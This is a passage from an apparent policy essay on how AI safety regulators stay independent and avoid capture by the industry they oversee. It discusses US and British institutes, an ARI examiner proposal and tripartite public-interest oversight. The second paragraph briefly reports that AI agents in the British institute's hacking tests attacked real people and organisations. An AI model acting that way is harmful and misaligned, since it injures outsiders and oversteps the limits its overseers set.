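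The centre has also lost some of its independence. The Associated Press reports that it has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its safety assessments. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to help the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

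The British institute isn't independent of ministers either, since it belongs to a government department. But it still publishes its findings, and its report on the July hacking tests described how agents had attacked real people and organisations during its own experiments. Publishing such an embarrassing result is better evidence of independence than the institute's position in government. Congress could require the American centre to publish its assessments by a fixed date, with a confidential annex for details that would help attackers.

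### When the regulator grows too close

Cooperation also risks capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery, because the same officials meet the same companies for years, depend on them for information and may hope to work for them. The dependence is unusually strong in AI because the companies have most of the experts and are offering to help design the tests. Khan warns that an agency which keeps revising its standards is continually open to influence from the most technically capable party. Rotating inspectors frequently and limiting direct moves into industry jobs can help, but rotation also removes people who know a company well enough to notice what is missing.

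*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the American advocacy group ARI, aims to keep expertise inside the government. Federal examiners would oversee each developer continuously, as Federal Reserve staff do at the largest banks, and an incident report or a whistleblower could prompt an extra examination. If enough good private verifiers appeared, the government would accredit and inspect them. Each developer would eventually have two verifiers for each type of risk, one that it chose and one that the government assigned, so officials could see whether the chosen one was more lenient. The government would always do some examinations itself to keep the skill. The plan addresses the problem of auditors who want to please their clients, but permanent examiners can also become too sympathetic to the people they work beside.

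Ayres and Braithwaite recognised in *Responsive Regulation* that the long relationships that make cooperation possible also make it easier for an industry to capture its regulator. They proposed adding a public-interest group as a third party. The group would see all the information the regulator sees, join its negotiations with the company, and be able to take the company to court if the regulator did not. An industry would then have to win over both the group and the regulator. Other groups could compete for the role, so a group that became too friendly with the industry might lose it.

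*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that interest groups exert influence more subtly than this proposal allows for, so the proposal is unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare. A group might depend on donors who own shares in AI companies, or raise more money by exaggerating a danger. Companies could also be less candid with a group present, especially if they expected it to sue them over what they disclosed.

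A group could have some of these powers without the others. In AI, a few vetted members of a public-interest group could read the full incident file, under the same secrecy rules as the regulator's staff, and object before the regulator accepted a repair. The regulator would have to answer in writing, and the group could ask a court to review the regulator's refusal to act. If the group couldn't sue the company directly, the company would have less reason to hold back information. An official who wanted to close a case quietly would still have to explain the decision to someone who had read the same evidence.
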